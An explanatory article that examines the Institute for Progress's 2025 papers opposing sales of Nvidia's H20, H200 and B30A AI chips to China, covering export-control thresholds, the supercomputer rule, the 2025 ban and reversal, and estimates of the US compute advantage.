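# The Institute for Progress's case against selling Nvidia's H20, H200 and Blackwell chips to China

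## The chips, the export rules and the Institute for Progress

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a Washington think tank, founded in 2022, that works on science, technology and immigration policy. Since April 2025 it has argued against selling three AI chips from the American company Nvidia to China. The H20 is a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H200, from 2024, is much faster. The B30A is a proposed cut-down Blackwell chip, from the generation after the H200's.

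According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2025), China produces more science and engineering PhDs than the United States, has several times the electricity generation capacity and can draw on the same public internet data, but it lacks chips. Chris McGuire describes the balance in much the same way in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. If this assessment is right, every large sale reduces the only advantage the United States has. Defenders of the sales answer that Chinese companies cut off from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and fund its improvement.

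### Who is behind the papers

The Institute for Progress' *Team* page lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation among the organization's funders, and states that it takes no donations from corporations or foreign governments. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* notice records a starting grant of $2,215,000 in October 2021, and its *Institute for Progress General Support 2023* records three more grants worth $9,341,660 over three years. Open Philanthropy classified this money under innovation policy, not under its separate program on risks from advanced AI. Now called Coefficient Giving, the funder announced in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) that it had hired one of IFP's two founders.

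Four IFP staff members worked on the chip papers. Tim Fist and Tao Burga worked on the first, about the H20, in April 2025. Saif Khan and Georgia Adamson joined them for the B30A paper that October. All four worked on the December paper about the H200, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025). Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H20 and H200.

The Institute for Progress's website gives the backgrounds of Saif Khan, Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Georgia Adamson. Khan has the most government experience. He was counselor for critical and emerging technologies to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department runs export controls, and handled semiconductor policy at the White House's National Security Council. Fist previously worked at an AI hardware company and at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Burga worked on computing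 policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Adamson worked on AI policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Adamson has since become a senior policy adviser in the Commerce Department.

### What limits a chip

Companies train an AI model by running huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Inference matters more now that reasoning models produce long stretches of working before they answer and labs use the output of existing models to build better ones. It used to seem less important than training, because it mainly meant serving customers after a model was built. The arguments in ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* and the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* both depend on this shift.

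The two jobs strain different parts of a chip. A processor die, a piece of silicon, does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the model, the input and the results. Memory bandwidth is how fast data moves between the memory and the processor, measured in terabytes (trillions of bytes) per second.

Training is limited mostly by how fast the chip does arithmetic, and inference by how fast it reads from memory. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the weights out of memory. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, uses all of them for every token and stores each in one byte, for a total of 100 gigabytes. An H200 moves 4.8 terabytes a second, so it can read the whole model at most 48 times a second. A single user therefore gets at most 48 tokens a second from that chip, however fast its processor.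 Operators can get more tokens in total by serving many users with each reading of the weights, but the processor is still often idle until data arrives from memory. Arithmetic is the bottleneck only in the opening stage of inference, when the chip processes the user's whole question at once.

Number formats complicate the comparison between Hopper and Blackwell chips. FP16, FP8 and FP4 store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits speeds up arithmetic and reduces the amount of data to move, but increases rounding error. Blackwell chips can calculate in FP4, while Hopper chips can't go below FP8. A Hopper chip can still get part of the benefit by storing its weights in FP4 and calculating in FP8, which halves the memory traffic. In December 2025, Khan and colleagues wrote that they knew of no frontier lab training large models in a way that used Blackwell's extra FP4 speed.

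### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, combines a chip's speed and number format in one measure, total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. If a chip supports several formats, BIS uses the highest result.

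The H200 performs 1,979 trillion FP8 operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The H20 performs 296 trillion, so its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368. The H200's TPP is therefore 6.7 times the H20's. The Institute for Progress writes "almost 6x", perhaps because it calculated the increase (5.7 times the H20's TPP) and then described it as the ratio between the two chips. McGuire writes "over six times".

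TPP is harder to interpret for Blackwell chips because it varies with the number format. The B300, Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, runs three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so its TPP is 60,000 in FP4 but only 40,000 in FP8. That is either 3.8 or 2.5 times the H200's TPP, depending on whether users run the chip in FP4.

| Chip | Description | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
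| H20 | Hopper chip slowed for China | 2,368 | 4.0 | $10,000–13,000 |
| H100 | Nvidia's flagship of 2022 | 15,832 | 3.35 | about $25,000 (implied) |
| H200 | H100 with more and faster memory | 15,832 | 4.8 | $40,000–55,000 reported; about $30,000 implied |
| B30A | Cut-down Blackwell; press reports about an unreleased chip | 30,000 | 4.0 | $22,500 |
| B300 | Top Blackwell chip | 60,000 | 8.0 | $53,000 |
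| Ascend 910C | Huawei's best chip of 2025 | 12,000–12,700 | 3.2 | about $26,000 (implied) |

The prices are the least certain figures in this table. Those marked as implied are calculated from other numbers in IFP's papers. In one paper, IFP estimates Nvidia's data-center chip revenue for the year at $154.7 billion and attributes about $136 billion of it to Blackwells. Dividing the rest among 743,000 H100s gives about $25,000 each. In the same paper, IFP rates the B30A at 2.9 times the processing per dollar of Huawei's 910C, which implies a price of about $26,000 for the 910C.

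The Institute for Progress (IFP) finds that the H200 delivers 70 percent of the B300's FP8 processing per dollar, which implies an H200 price of about $30,000. At $47,500, the middle of the reported range, that figure falls to 44 percent, and memory bandwidth per dollar, which IFP rates as similar for the two chips, falls to two thirds of the B300's. Rental prices support the lower price. IFP reports that an eight-chip H200 server rents for 55 percent as much as a B300 server, and 55 percent of the B300's $53,000 price is about $29,000. It is plausible that the H200 is good value, but this depends on a price that buyers might not get in a shortage.

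On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910C has roughly 80 percent of the performance of an H100, but McGuire cites researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, who found that it performs only 60 percent as well. Huawei has since released the Ascend 950PR, which David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2026, still places behind the H100.

### Why price matters more than the single chip

Companies train frontier models on clusters of thousands of chips, so a buyer with slower chips can often make up the difference by buying more. In June 2025, Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 newer Blackwells. The Hoppers supplied over 70 percent of its FP8 processing power. IFP therefore cares less about how fast a chip is than about how much performance a dollar buys and how many chips are for sale. The B30A alarmed IFP because it offers half the performance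 of a B300 for less than half the price. A buyer could roughly match a B300 by ordering two, although the second chip requires extra cabling and server parts.

On the same test, the H20 is a bad buy for training but good value for memory bandwidth. Matching one H200's processing power takes 6.7 H20s, which cost $67,000 to $87,000. But at $11,500, an H20 provides about 350 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth for every $1,000, more than double what an H200 provides even at $30,000.

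In an appendix, the Institute for Progress estimates that Blackwell systems offer 1.7 times the inference performance of an H200 for the same price, compared with the 30 times that Nvidia advertises before adjusting for price. The Institute divides Nvidia's figure by 2 because Nvidia compared FP4 with FP8, by 3.5 because Nvidia's test favored systems that tightly link 72 chips, while H200s come in groups of eight, and by 2.5 to account for price.

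Two of those divisors seem to overstate the H200's value. The networking divisor assumes that Chinese buyers could link H200s in large groups with a capability that Nvidia advertised in 2023 and no longer appears to sell. Industry experts told IFP that without it, the H200 is 2.5 to 5 times worse value for typical work on large mixture-of-experts models, which split their weights into parts and use only some of those parts for each token. The price divisor is also higher than IFP's own rental figures, in which Blackwell servers cost 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as an H200 server. Most training does not need such large linked groups, so buying more of an older chip works better for training than for the most demanding inference.

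### How Washington controls chips

BIS keeps a list of goods that need a license for export to particular countries. AI chips above the list's thresholds need a license to go to China, and those below can usually ship freely. BIS can refuse a license, cap the quantity or attach conditions. The controls also cover foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, so they apply to Nvidia's chips even though the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them.

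BIS can act faster by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which requires a license for a named product from then on without changing the published thresholds. Nvidia received one in August 2022 covering its A100 and H100 chips, and another in 2025 covering the H20. Separate rules apply based on how the buyer will use a chip, regardless of its speed. IFP based its legal argument against the H20 on one of these rules, which covers supercomputers in China.

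The first general thresholds, set in October 2022, required a license for a chip if it reached 4,800 on what is now the TPP scale and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100, a chip from 2020, just met both conditions. The second condition reflected the importance of clusters, since chips with slow links are harder to use together. Nvidia avoided the license requirement by keeping the H100's AI processing speed but cutting its links from 900 gigabytes per second to about 400. It sold the result in China as the H800, and DeepSeek was among the buyers.

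In October 2023 BIS closed that route. It dropped the condition about links, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license. To stop companies from selling many small, efficient chips instead, it added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimeters. A chip with a density of 5.92 or more needed a license if its TPP was at least 1,600. For chips below these limits, BIS added a second tier that required exporters to notify it before shipping. This tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and moderate density, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 or more.

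The H800 now needed a license, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below both tiers. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 below 2,400. Dividing that TPP by the die area of 814 square millimeters gives a density of 2.9.

Neither rule capped a processor's memory bandwidth. Nvidia could therefore cut the H20's arithmetic performance to 15 percent of the H100's and still give it faster memory, at 4.0 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. This 19 percent gain is close to the 20 percent advantage in inference that the Institute for Progress claims for the H20 over the H100. In December 2024 the US government restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China as a separate component, but an H20 with the memory attached remained legal to sell there.

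Chinese companies used the chip for more than inference. Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, a large open model it released in November 2024, on H20s. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made a million H20s that year. A million H20s have about as much processing power as 150,000 H100s and about as much memory bandwidth as 1.2 million.

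## The case against the H20 and the reversal of July 2025

In early April 2025, The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, enough to more than double the number in China. On April 15 the Institute for Progress published *The H20 Problem*, which argues that Washington should stop the shipments and that they were probably already illegal.

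The paper's technical argument is that the export thresholds had not kept up with the growing role of inference in building models. One new use of inference is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. The thresholds allowed exports of the H20, though IFP rated it 20 percent faster at inference than the restricted H100.

IFP also wrote that the order was over six times the size of xAI's Colossus cluster, which is true by number of chips. But 1.33 million H20s have the processing power of only about 200,000 H100s, or one Colossus. Their memory bandwidth matches that of about 1.6 million H100s, or eight Colossus clusters. So how worrying the order was depends on how good the H20 is at inference.

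### Where the 20 percent comes from

IFP took the figure from SemiAnalysis. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) put the H20's lead over the H100 at "over 20%". The article came out in November 2023, when Nvidia had samples of the chip but had not started mass production, so the figure can't be based on running H20s in large data centers.

It can't hold for all inference either. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), generating text for a single user takes only one or two operations per byte read, so the H20's faster memory matters more than its slow processor. When the chip reads the user's prompt, the processor matters more. BestHub, a technology site, reports a test on Llama2-13B, a small, older model, with 16 requests at a time. The H20 averaged 1.1 times the H100's speed, taking longer to produce the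 first word but writing faster after that.

The H20's lead also shrinks as an operator serves more users at once, because the processor does more work with each weight the chip reads. *SPAD* (2025), a study of specialized inference hardware, finds that arithmetic speed matters more to generation when batches are large. By a rough calculation that assumes each weight takes one byte and requires two operations per user, the H20's processor reaches its limit of 296 trillion operations a second at 37 users. The H100 catches up at about 44 users and is 6.7 times as fast at 295, where it reaches its own limit.

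This leaves out the stored context that a chip has to read separately for each user. Long conversations and long chains of reasoning make that context bigger, which helps the H20. But operators can generate training data in very large batches, since nobody is waiting for the answer. So the 20 percent figure describes small batches and long texts better than inference in general. Even where the H20 only matched the H100, it cost about half as much.

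### The supercomputer rule

IFP's legal argument rests on 15 CFR 744.23, not on the 20 percent. This rule covers chips far below the thresholds for AI chips. It applies if a chip is on a broad list of electronics, is going to a country under a US arms embargo and will end up in a "supercomputer". The list includes any chip that performs at least 8 trillion operations a second, and the H20 performs 296 trillion. China is under a US arms embargo, so the argument depends on what counts as a supercomputer.

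BIS defines a supercomputer as a computing system that reaches 200 petaflop/s in single precision (32-bit numbers), or 100 in double precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. One petaflop/s is a thousand trillion calculations a second. Racks 6.5 feet tall covering 6,400 square feet of floor would fill that volume.

The Institute for Progress calculated that 2,703 H20s, each performing 74 teraflop/s (trillion calculations a second), pass 200 petaflop/s. At $12,000 each, $16 billion buys 1.33 million chips, which the three buyers would have had to spread over 494 separate clusters to stay legal. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, IFP found that 2,703 chips fill 85 racks, which take up about 15,300 cubic feet including the aisles. That is well inside the volume limit, although BIS does not specify how much floor space or cooling equipment to count.

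The figure of 74 teraflop/s is weak because it is the H20's speed in TF32, an Nvidia format that has the range of a 32-bit number but calculates with only 19 bits. The rule refers to "single-precision (32-bit)" performance, which better fits FP32, the ordinary 32-bit format. IFP's own list of the chip's specifications gives its FP32 speed as 44 teraflop/s. The table shows what changes with that figure.

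| | TF32, as IFP calculated | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one H20 | 74 teraflop/s | 44 teraflop/s |
| H20s needed to reach 200 petaflop/s | 2,703 | 4,546 |
| Clusters needed to keep 1.33 million H20s legal | 494 | 294 |
| Space for a cluster at the limit | 15,300 cubic feet | about 25,500 cubic feet |
| Time to train Tencent's Hunyuan-Large at the limit | 113–253 days | 67–151 days |

The argument from the size of the order still holds, because a Chinese internet company is about as unlikely to build a hundred separate small clusters as it is to build 165. It also holds at the highest reported price. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market* cites a Reuters range of $12,000 to $15,000 per chip, and at $15,000 the order would still fill 235 clusters under the FP32 reading.

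But the choice of format does matter to another of IFP's claims, that DeepSeek probably broke the same rule when it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia rates full-speed Hopper chips like the H800 at 67 teraflop/s in FP32. At that rate the cluster totals 137 petaflop/s, which is under the limit, so it was a supercomputer only if TF32 counts.

Whether a group of chips counts as one "system" is also open to dispute. A data center for inference can consist of hundreds of eight-chip servers, each running its own copy of a model and hardly communicating with the others. BIS's notes to the definition describe a typical supercomputer as thousands of closely coupled cores working in parallel. Nvidia could argue that a data center full of independent servers does not fit that description, and the more IFP stresses that the H20 is an inference chip, the stronger that argument becomes. IFP answers that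 companies rarely build many small clusters when they could build a few big ones, because large clusters of connected chips are more efficient. This is convincing for training but less so for serving a model to customers.

Under the export rules, an exporter "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability of it, and it is not allowed to avoid finding out. IFP therefore did not have to prove that a particular buyer would build a supercomputer. An order big enough for hundreds of supercomputers is a fair reason to make Nvidia ask how the chips would be used, but it is weaker support for IFP's statement that the orders were "likely" illegal.

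### The evidence about Tencent

IFP's other evidence was that Tencent had probably built such a cluster before, to train Hunyuan-Large. The model reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. IFP assumed that the chips ran at 40 to 90 percent of their full speed, so the job would take between four and nine months on 2,703 H20s, and probably closer to nine. DeepSeek trained V3, a model of about the same size, in less than two months. IFP concluded that Tencent had most likely used more chips than the rule allows.

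Recalculating with the H20's 16-bit speed of 148 teraflop/s confirms the figures in months. However, a footnote in the same paper gives the time as 67 to 151 days. A cluster of about 4,545 chips would take exactly that long, so IFP seems to have used the FP32 limit for the footnote and the TF32 limit for the text. Under the FP32 limit, Tencent could have trained the model legally in about five months at 40 percent efficiency, which is slow for a large company but plausible.

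Tencent has not disclosed how long the training took, and it is not certain that the company trained the whole model on H20s. Its published code mentions the chip in instructions for fine-tuning, which is the much smaller job of adjusting an existing model. IFP also cites an independent analysis that supports the claim that H20s were used in training. In its summary, IFP states as fact that Tencent put H20s in a facility that trained a large model, but it later writes, more accurately, that Tencent "may have" used them. The million H20s already in China are better evidence, since keeping them all legal would have taken 370 clusters under IFP's limit or 220 under the looser one.

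### What IFP wanted Washington to do

*The H20 Problem* ends with five recommendations:

1. BIS should send Nvidia an is-informed letter to stop the shipments, or at least a "red flag" letter that obliges the company to investigate.
2. Nvidia should find out whether its customers had already broken the supercomputer rule, and hold the chips back if it could not explain the warning signs.
3. BIS should write a rule for inference chips. It could restrict data-center chips packaged with memory that BIS already controls as a separate component, or add memory bandwidth to the thresholds.
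4. The White House should set up a technical team to spot such gaps early, ideally in the AI Safety Institute at NIST, the federal standards agency.
5. BIS should give chipmakers a reason to add location checks, for example by making exports easier for chips that have them. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was.

Tim Fist had pressed for the technical team a week earlier, on April 8, in testimony to a House Science Committee hearing on DeepSeek. His written testimony, *What Lessons Should the US Learn From DeepSeek?* (Fist 2025), does not name the H20 and deals mostly with research, energy and talent. On chips, he told the committee that DeepSeek's V3 was about as good as an American model from eight months earlier and that DeepSeek depended on Nvidia's hardware. He said export controls had "gaps and flaws" but called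 them "the main — and perhaps only — obstacle" to China catching up in AI. CyberScoop reported that several witnesses wanted the restrictions to continue.

Fist also played down how cheaply DeepSeek had trained V3. He estimated that across the industry, the cost of reaching the same performance falls fourfold each year, and he judged V3 to be close to that trend. His figures don't quite fit that judgment, because eight months of the trend would cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5, and he put V3's cost at about a tenth of that of comparable American models. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that DeepSeek had found savings of its own, and that the shortage of chips was holding it back less than he implied.

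### The April ban

Shortly after IFP published its paper, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a license to sell the H20 to China. Days earlier, NPR had reported that the administration had dropped plans to restrict the chip after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club.

In a note added to its paper, IFP wrote that the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violated the supercomputer rule, as IFP had concluded. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025) describes only a license requirement, based on concern that the chips would power Chinese supercomputers. The government had adopted IFP's reasoning but, as far as is known, had not found that anyone had broken the rule. IFP probably didn't cause the decision. Fist told an interviewer the next day that IFP could not take much credit, because a lot had been going on behind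 the scenes. He also had some sympathy for Nvidia, which had designed a chip to fit the published limits and then lost the market for it.

By May, Fist was more critical. In an interview on May 16, as summarized in TBPN Digest's *Tim Fist on the Nvidia-China H20 chip saga* (2025), he took Nvidia's plan for a research center in Shanghai as a sign that the company put sales ahead of the purpose of the controls. He also argued that the number of chips China could get mattered as much as their quality, so Washington should limit both what Chinese companies buy abroad and what Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC can make at home.

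The same summary mentions $5.5 billion of H20 inventory that Nvidia could no longer sell. This complicates another of IFP's arguments, that every H20 made for China used factory capacity that could have made a chip for an American buyer. That may have been true of future orders, but a ban freed no capacity for chips Nvidia had already built.

### The July reversal

The ban lasted three months. In mid-July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licenses for the H20. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the decision as part of negotiations with Beijing over rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and many electronics. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, also sees it as a bargain in which China relaxed its control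 over rare earths in return for limited access to chips.

BIS can license an export that the supercomputer rule covers, so the administration did not have to show that its April concern was mistaken. The reasons it gave in July had little to do with that concern. One was that selling some chips would keep Chinese developers on American technology and away from Huawei. Lutnick also played down the chip, calling it only Nvidia's "fourth best", as quoted in *20 national security experts urge Trump administration to restrict Nvidia H20 sales*.

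Whether the H20 is Nvidia's fourth-best chip depends on the measure. It ranks much lower in processing power, with less than half the TPP of the A100 from 2020. It ranks about fourth in memory bandwidth, behind the two main Blackwell chips and the H200 and ahead of the H100. But a chip's rank in Nvidia's catalog is a poor guide to its value to a buyer who can't get the top three.

Critics instead compared the H20 with Chinese chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on July 18. He argued that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything that Chinese firms mass-produce, especially in memory, according to the committee's summary of his letter, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025). This is correct for memory bandwidth, but Huawei's 910C has about five times the H20's arithmetic performance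 on paper. On July 28, 20 national security experts signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025), which calls the H20 "not an outdated AI chip". The signatories included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) published no paper on the reversal that summer, and its list of Fist's publications has nothing on chip exports between April and late October. Its case against the "fourth best" argument therefore has to come from its April paper. There IFP put the inference performance of Huawei's 910C at about 60 percent of the H100's and that of the H20 at 120 percent, so one H20 matches about two 910Cs. It also estimated that Huawei had parts for only about a million 910Cs. If these figures are roughly right, Nvidia's fourth-best chip was still the best inference chip that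 Chinese companies could buy in quantity.

In August, Saif Khan told Domino Theory for its article *Why Nvidia's B30A Could Destroy the U.S.'s AI Advantage* that total computing power matters more than the power of any single chip. His point about the B30A also applies to an order of 1.3 million H20s.

Nvidia defended the sales on different grounds, saying in a statement quoted by The National (2025) that the H20 won American technology the support of developers worldwide and did not help anyone's military. It added that the government had "full visibility and authority over every H20 transaction". IFP had asked for location checks because sales records don't show where a chip is running a year later. Moolenaar said it was a matter of "when, not if" some H20s reached a Chinese military supercomputer.

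Nvidia also claimed on X that the H20 controls "didn't slow China" and only hurt American leadership (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn’t stop China’s AI progress*). The ban lasted three months and China already had a million H20s, so it is poor evidence for or against this claim.

### Fifteen percent for Washington, and a cold reception in Beijing

The terms changed again on August 11, when Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips in China in return for export licenses. RANE (2025), a risk consultancy, lists the H20 and AMD's MI308 among the chips. The payment comes to $1,800 on a $12,000 H20 and would have been $2.4 billion on the whole $16 billion order. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) describes disbelief among security, economics and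 legal experts. Taking a share of the revenue did nothing to reduce any danger the chips posed. Senators Mark Warner and Chuck Schumer, both Democrats, wrote to Trump that the deal "blatantly violates the purpose of export control laws".

Trump called the H20 "obsolete". Beijing did more to stop the sales than his critics in Congress did. Domino Theory reports that Chinese regulators urged companies not to buy the chip, that demand collapsed and that Nvidia halted production. Lutnick had said that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, a remark that Chinese officials reportedly found especially insulting. Analysts also saw a clear industrial motive, since Chinese companies that went without the H20 might buy from Huawei instead. In *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*, Gordon (2025) wrote in Fortune that at the end of August Nvidia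 did not know whether it would sell anything in a market that Huang valued at $50 billion.

By October, Chinese regulators had gone from discouraging purchases of the H20 to banning them. The Institute for Progress thought they might be trying to help Chinese chipmakers or to get something better from Washington. Trump had already suggested selling China a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent, which would still have 12 to 17 times the computing power of the H20.

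## How much computing power the sales would give China

The cut-down Blackwell that Trump had in mind was probably the B30A. On October 25, 2025, a few days before he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, the Institute for Progress published an estimate of how selling the chip would affect the US compute advantage. IFP defines this as the AI computing power the United States gains from one year's chip production divided by what China gains. It estimated the 2026 advantage at 31x with no exports and no smuggling, and at 4x or less if Washington approved B30A sales.

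### How the estimate works

IFP counts chips in B300-equivalents, so two B30As count as one B300. In its starting figures for 2026, American companies produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents, mostly in Taiwanese factories, and Chinese companies produce 167,000. Of the American chips that don't go to China, 75 percent go to buyers in the United States. The other 25 percent go to partner countries, and IFP counts them in neither country's total.

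If chipmakers can't expand production to meet Chinese orders (inelastic supply), every chip sold to China is one fewer for everybody else:

advantage = 0.75 × (US production − sales to China) ÷ (sales to China + Chinese production)

If they can expand (elastic supply), nobody else loses chips, and "− sales to China" drops out of the formula.

With no sales, the United States gets 0.75 × 6.89 million, or 5.17 million. Dividing that by 167,000 gives 31.

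In IFP's conservative export case, China buys 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output, which matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. Nvidia accounts for 4.34 million of the 6.89 million, so China buys 1.13 million. Adding its own production brings China's total to 1.30 million, nearly eight times what it makes itself. The United States gets 5.17 million, or 4.0 times China's total, if supply is elastic, but only 4.32 million, or 3.3 times China's total, if supply is inelastic.

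In the most extreme case, China buys 45 percent of all American AI chips, or 3.10 million. If supply is inelastic, that leaves the United States with 2.84 million chips and China with 3.27 million, about 1.1 times as many. For this to happen, Google and Amazon, which normally rent out their chips, would have to start selling them to China or build big data centers there. It is hard to imagine them doing either, and IFP itself calls the case extreme.

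| Case for 2026 | Chips China gets from US companies (millions of B300-equivalents) | US advantage, elastic supply | US advantage, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 0 | 31x | 31x |
| No exports, 4% smuggled | 0.28 | 11.7x | 11.2x |
| 26% of Nvidia's output | 1.13 | 4.0x | 3.3x |
| 45% of Nvidia's output | 1.95 | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| 45% of all US output | 3.10 | 1.6x | China ahead by 1.1x |

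The paper has a misprint in the elastic version of the last case. It gives China's purchases as 31 percent of planned output, which would make the advantage 2.2x, but the 1.6x it reports is right only if purchases are 45 percent. The 31 percent is China's share of total output after chipmakers expand production to fill the orders (45 ÷ 145).

The 31x figure is also a generous starting point, because it assumes that smuggling stops. With smuggling at the level IFP expects, the advantage is 11x or 12x before any legal sales. Selling China a quarter of Nvidia's output would then cut the advantage to about a third of that, which is still a big loss but smaller than the drop to an eighth or a ninth when starting from 31x.

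Chinese production is the least certain input, but it affects the estimates for large sales much less than the headline 31x. IFP averaged two forecasts for Huawei, 62,000 B300-equivalents from SemiAnalysis and 160,000 from Bloomberg, and added 50% for other Chinese chip designers. If Chinese production were double IFP's figure, the 31x would fall to 15.5x, but the 3.3x in the conservative case would fall only to 3.0x, because imports make up most of what China gets in that case.

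### Production and smuggling, checked against 2026

In 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips that year, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is about 232,000 B300-equivalents, roughly double the 111,000 that IFP had assumed for Huawei.

Epoch AI also expects Nvidia to beat IFP's forecast, producing the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, measured in FP8, rather than about 11 million. With IFP's other assumptions unchanged, its formula gives an advantage of 21x in FP8 whether it uses Epoch AI's numbers or IFP's own, because the two errors cancel out. IFP's assumption that Nvidia makes 63 percent of American AI computing power looks about right. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia at 65.5 percent of the computing power that five leading suppliers, including Huawei, shipped in the last quarter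 of 2025.

IFP's 4 percent figure for smuggling is based on an estimate that 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024. Tim Fist had co-written that estimate for the Center for New American Security. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is a partly independent check, though its model draws on the same work and Fist commented on it. It uses indictments and reporting on China's gray market to estimate that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025, about 3.5 percent of the American production IFP estimated for that year. The 90 percent range is 189,000 to 1.3 million, or roughly 1 to 9 percent.

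*No Red Flags*, from SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), gives a newer estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Based on server power draw, that is roughly 1.2 million H200s or 800,000 B300s. Smuggling at 4 percent of production from 2024 to 2026 would fall between those two amounts, so IFP's assumption seems reasonable.

### What an equally powerful cluster would cost

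Having enough chips in total doesn't settle whether a Chinese lab could afford a cluster as good as an American one. For the B30A, the Institute for Progress compared two eight-chip B30A servers with one eight-chip B300 server. The pair would cost 1.1 times as much and use about 0.8 times the energy. Networking would cost twice as much because there are twice as many chips to connect. IFP weighted these by the typical costs of a training cluster, which are 71 percent servers, 19 percent networking and 10 percent energy:

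0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

IFP's summary rounds this to "about 20%" extra. The B30A server price is mostly guesswork, since nobody had published one. IFP estimated it by multiplying the price of a single B30A chip by the ratio of server to chip prices for the H20, and did the same for the B300 using the H200's ratio. For the H200 chip, it used the reported price of $40,000 to $55,000. If it had used the roughly $30,000 that its later paper implies, a B30A cluster would cost about the same as a B300 cluster. If the estimate is off, it probably makes the B30A look too expensive.

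On December 7 IFP published a second paper, about the H200, using the same method. Matching one B300 server at FP8 precision takes 2.25 H200 servers. Renting them costs 1.23 times as much, networking 2.25 times and energy 1.5 times. The weighted total cost is 1.45 times as high, which IFP describes as around 50 percent extra. IFP expected the Chinese government to cover part of the difference.

That figure holds only while labs train in FP8. If they learn to train large models in FP4, which Hopper chips don't support, it would take 6.75 H200 servers to match one B300 server, and the H200 cluster would cost more than four times as much. The sooner this happens, the less of a threat the H200 becomes, but industry experts told IFP it was an open question whether labs would manage it.

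For inference, IFP cut Nvidia's figure of a 30-fold Blackwell lead to an estimated 1.7-fold, and it supported that estimate with another Nvidia benchmark. In that test, which used FP8 and no large group of linked chips, a B200 was 4.3 times as fast as an H200. Dividing by IFP's price ratio of 2.5 gives 1.7 again, but dividing by the 1.6-fold difference in rental prices gives 2.7. IFP's summary gives a range from parity to a fivefold lead, depending on the work, which is easier to defend than the 1.7 estimate.

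### The H200 numbers, and why volume matters most

The H200 paper estimates that the American advantage would be 21x to 49x without exports or smuggling. The low figure is the earlier estimate of 31x, recalculated in FP8, where a B300's lead over Chinese chips is a third smaller. The high figure assumes that American companies make full use of FP4. IFP thought that FP4 could triple the speed of about 70 percent of their computing power.

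The paper contradicts itself on unrestricted H200 sales. The summary says the advantage would shrink to between 6.7x and 1.2x. The body gives two ranges, 4.0x to 1.3x and 6.7x to 2.1x, and says both apply if American companies use FP4. The first range must be for companies that don't use FP4, so the word "not" was probably left out. That still doesn't explain why the low end is 1.2x in the summary and 1.3x in the body. All these ranges show a large loss, and they are wide because they cover everything from moderate to enormous sales.

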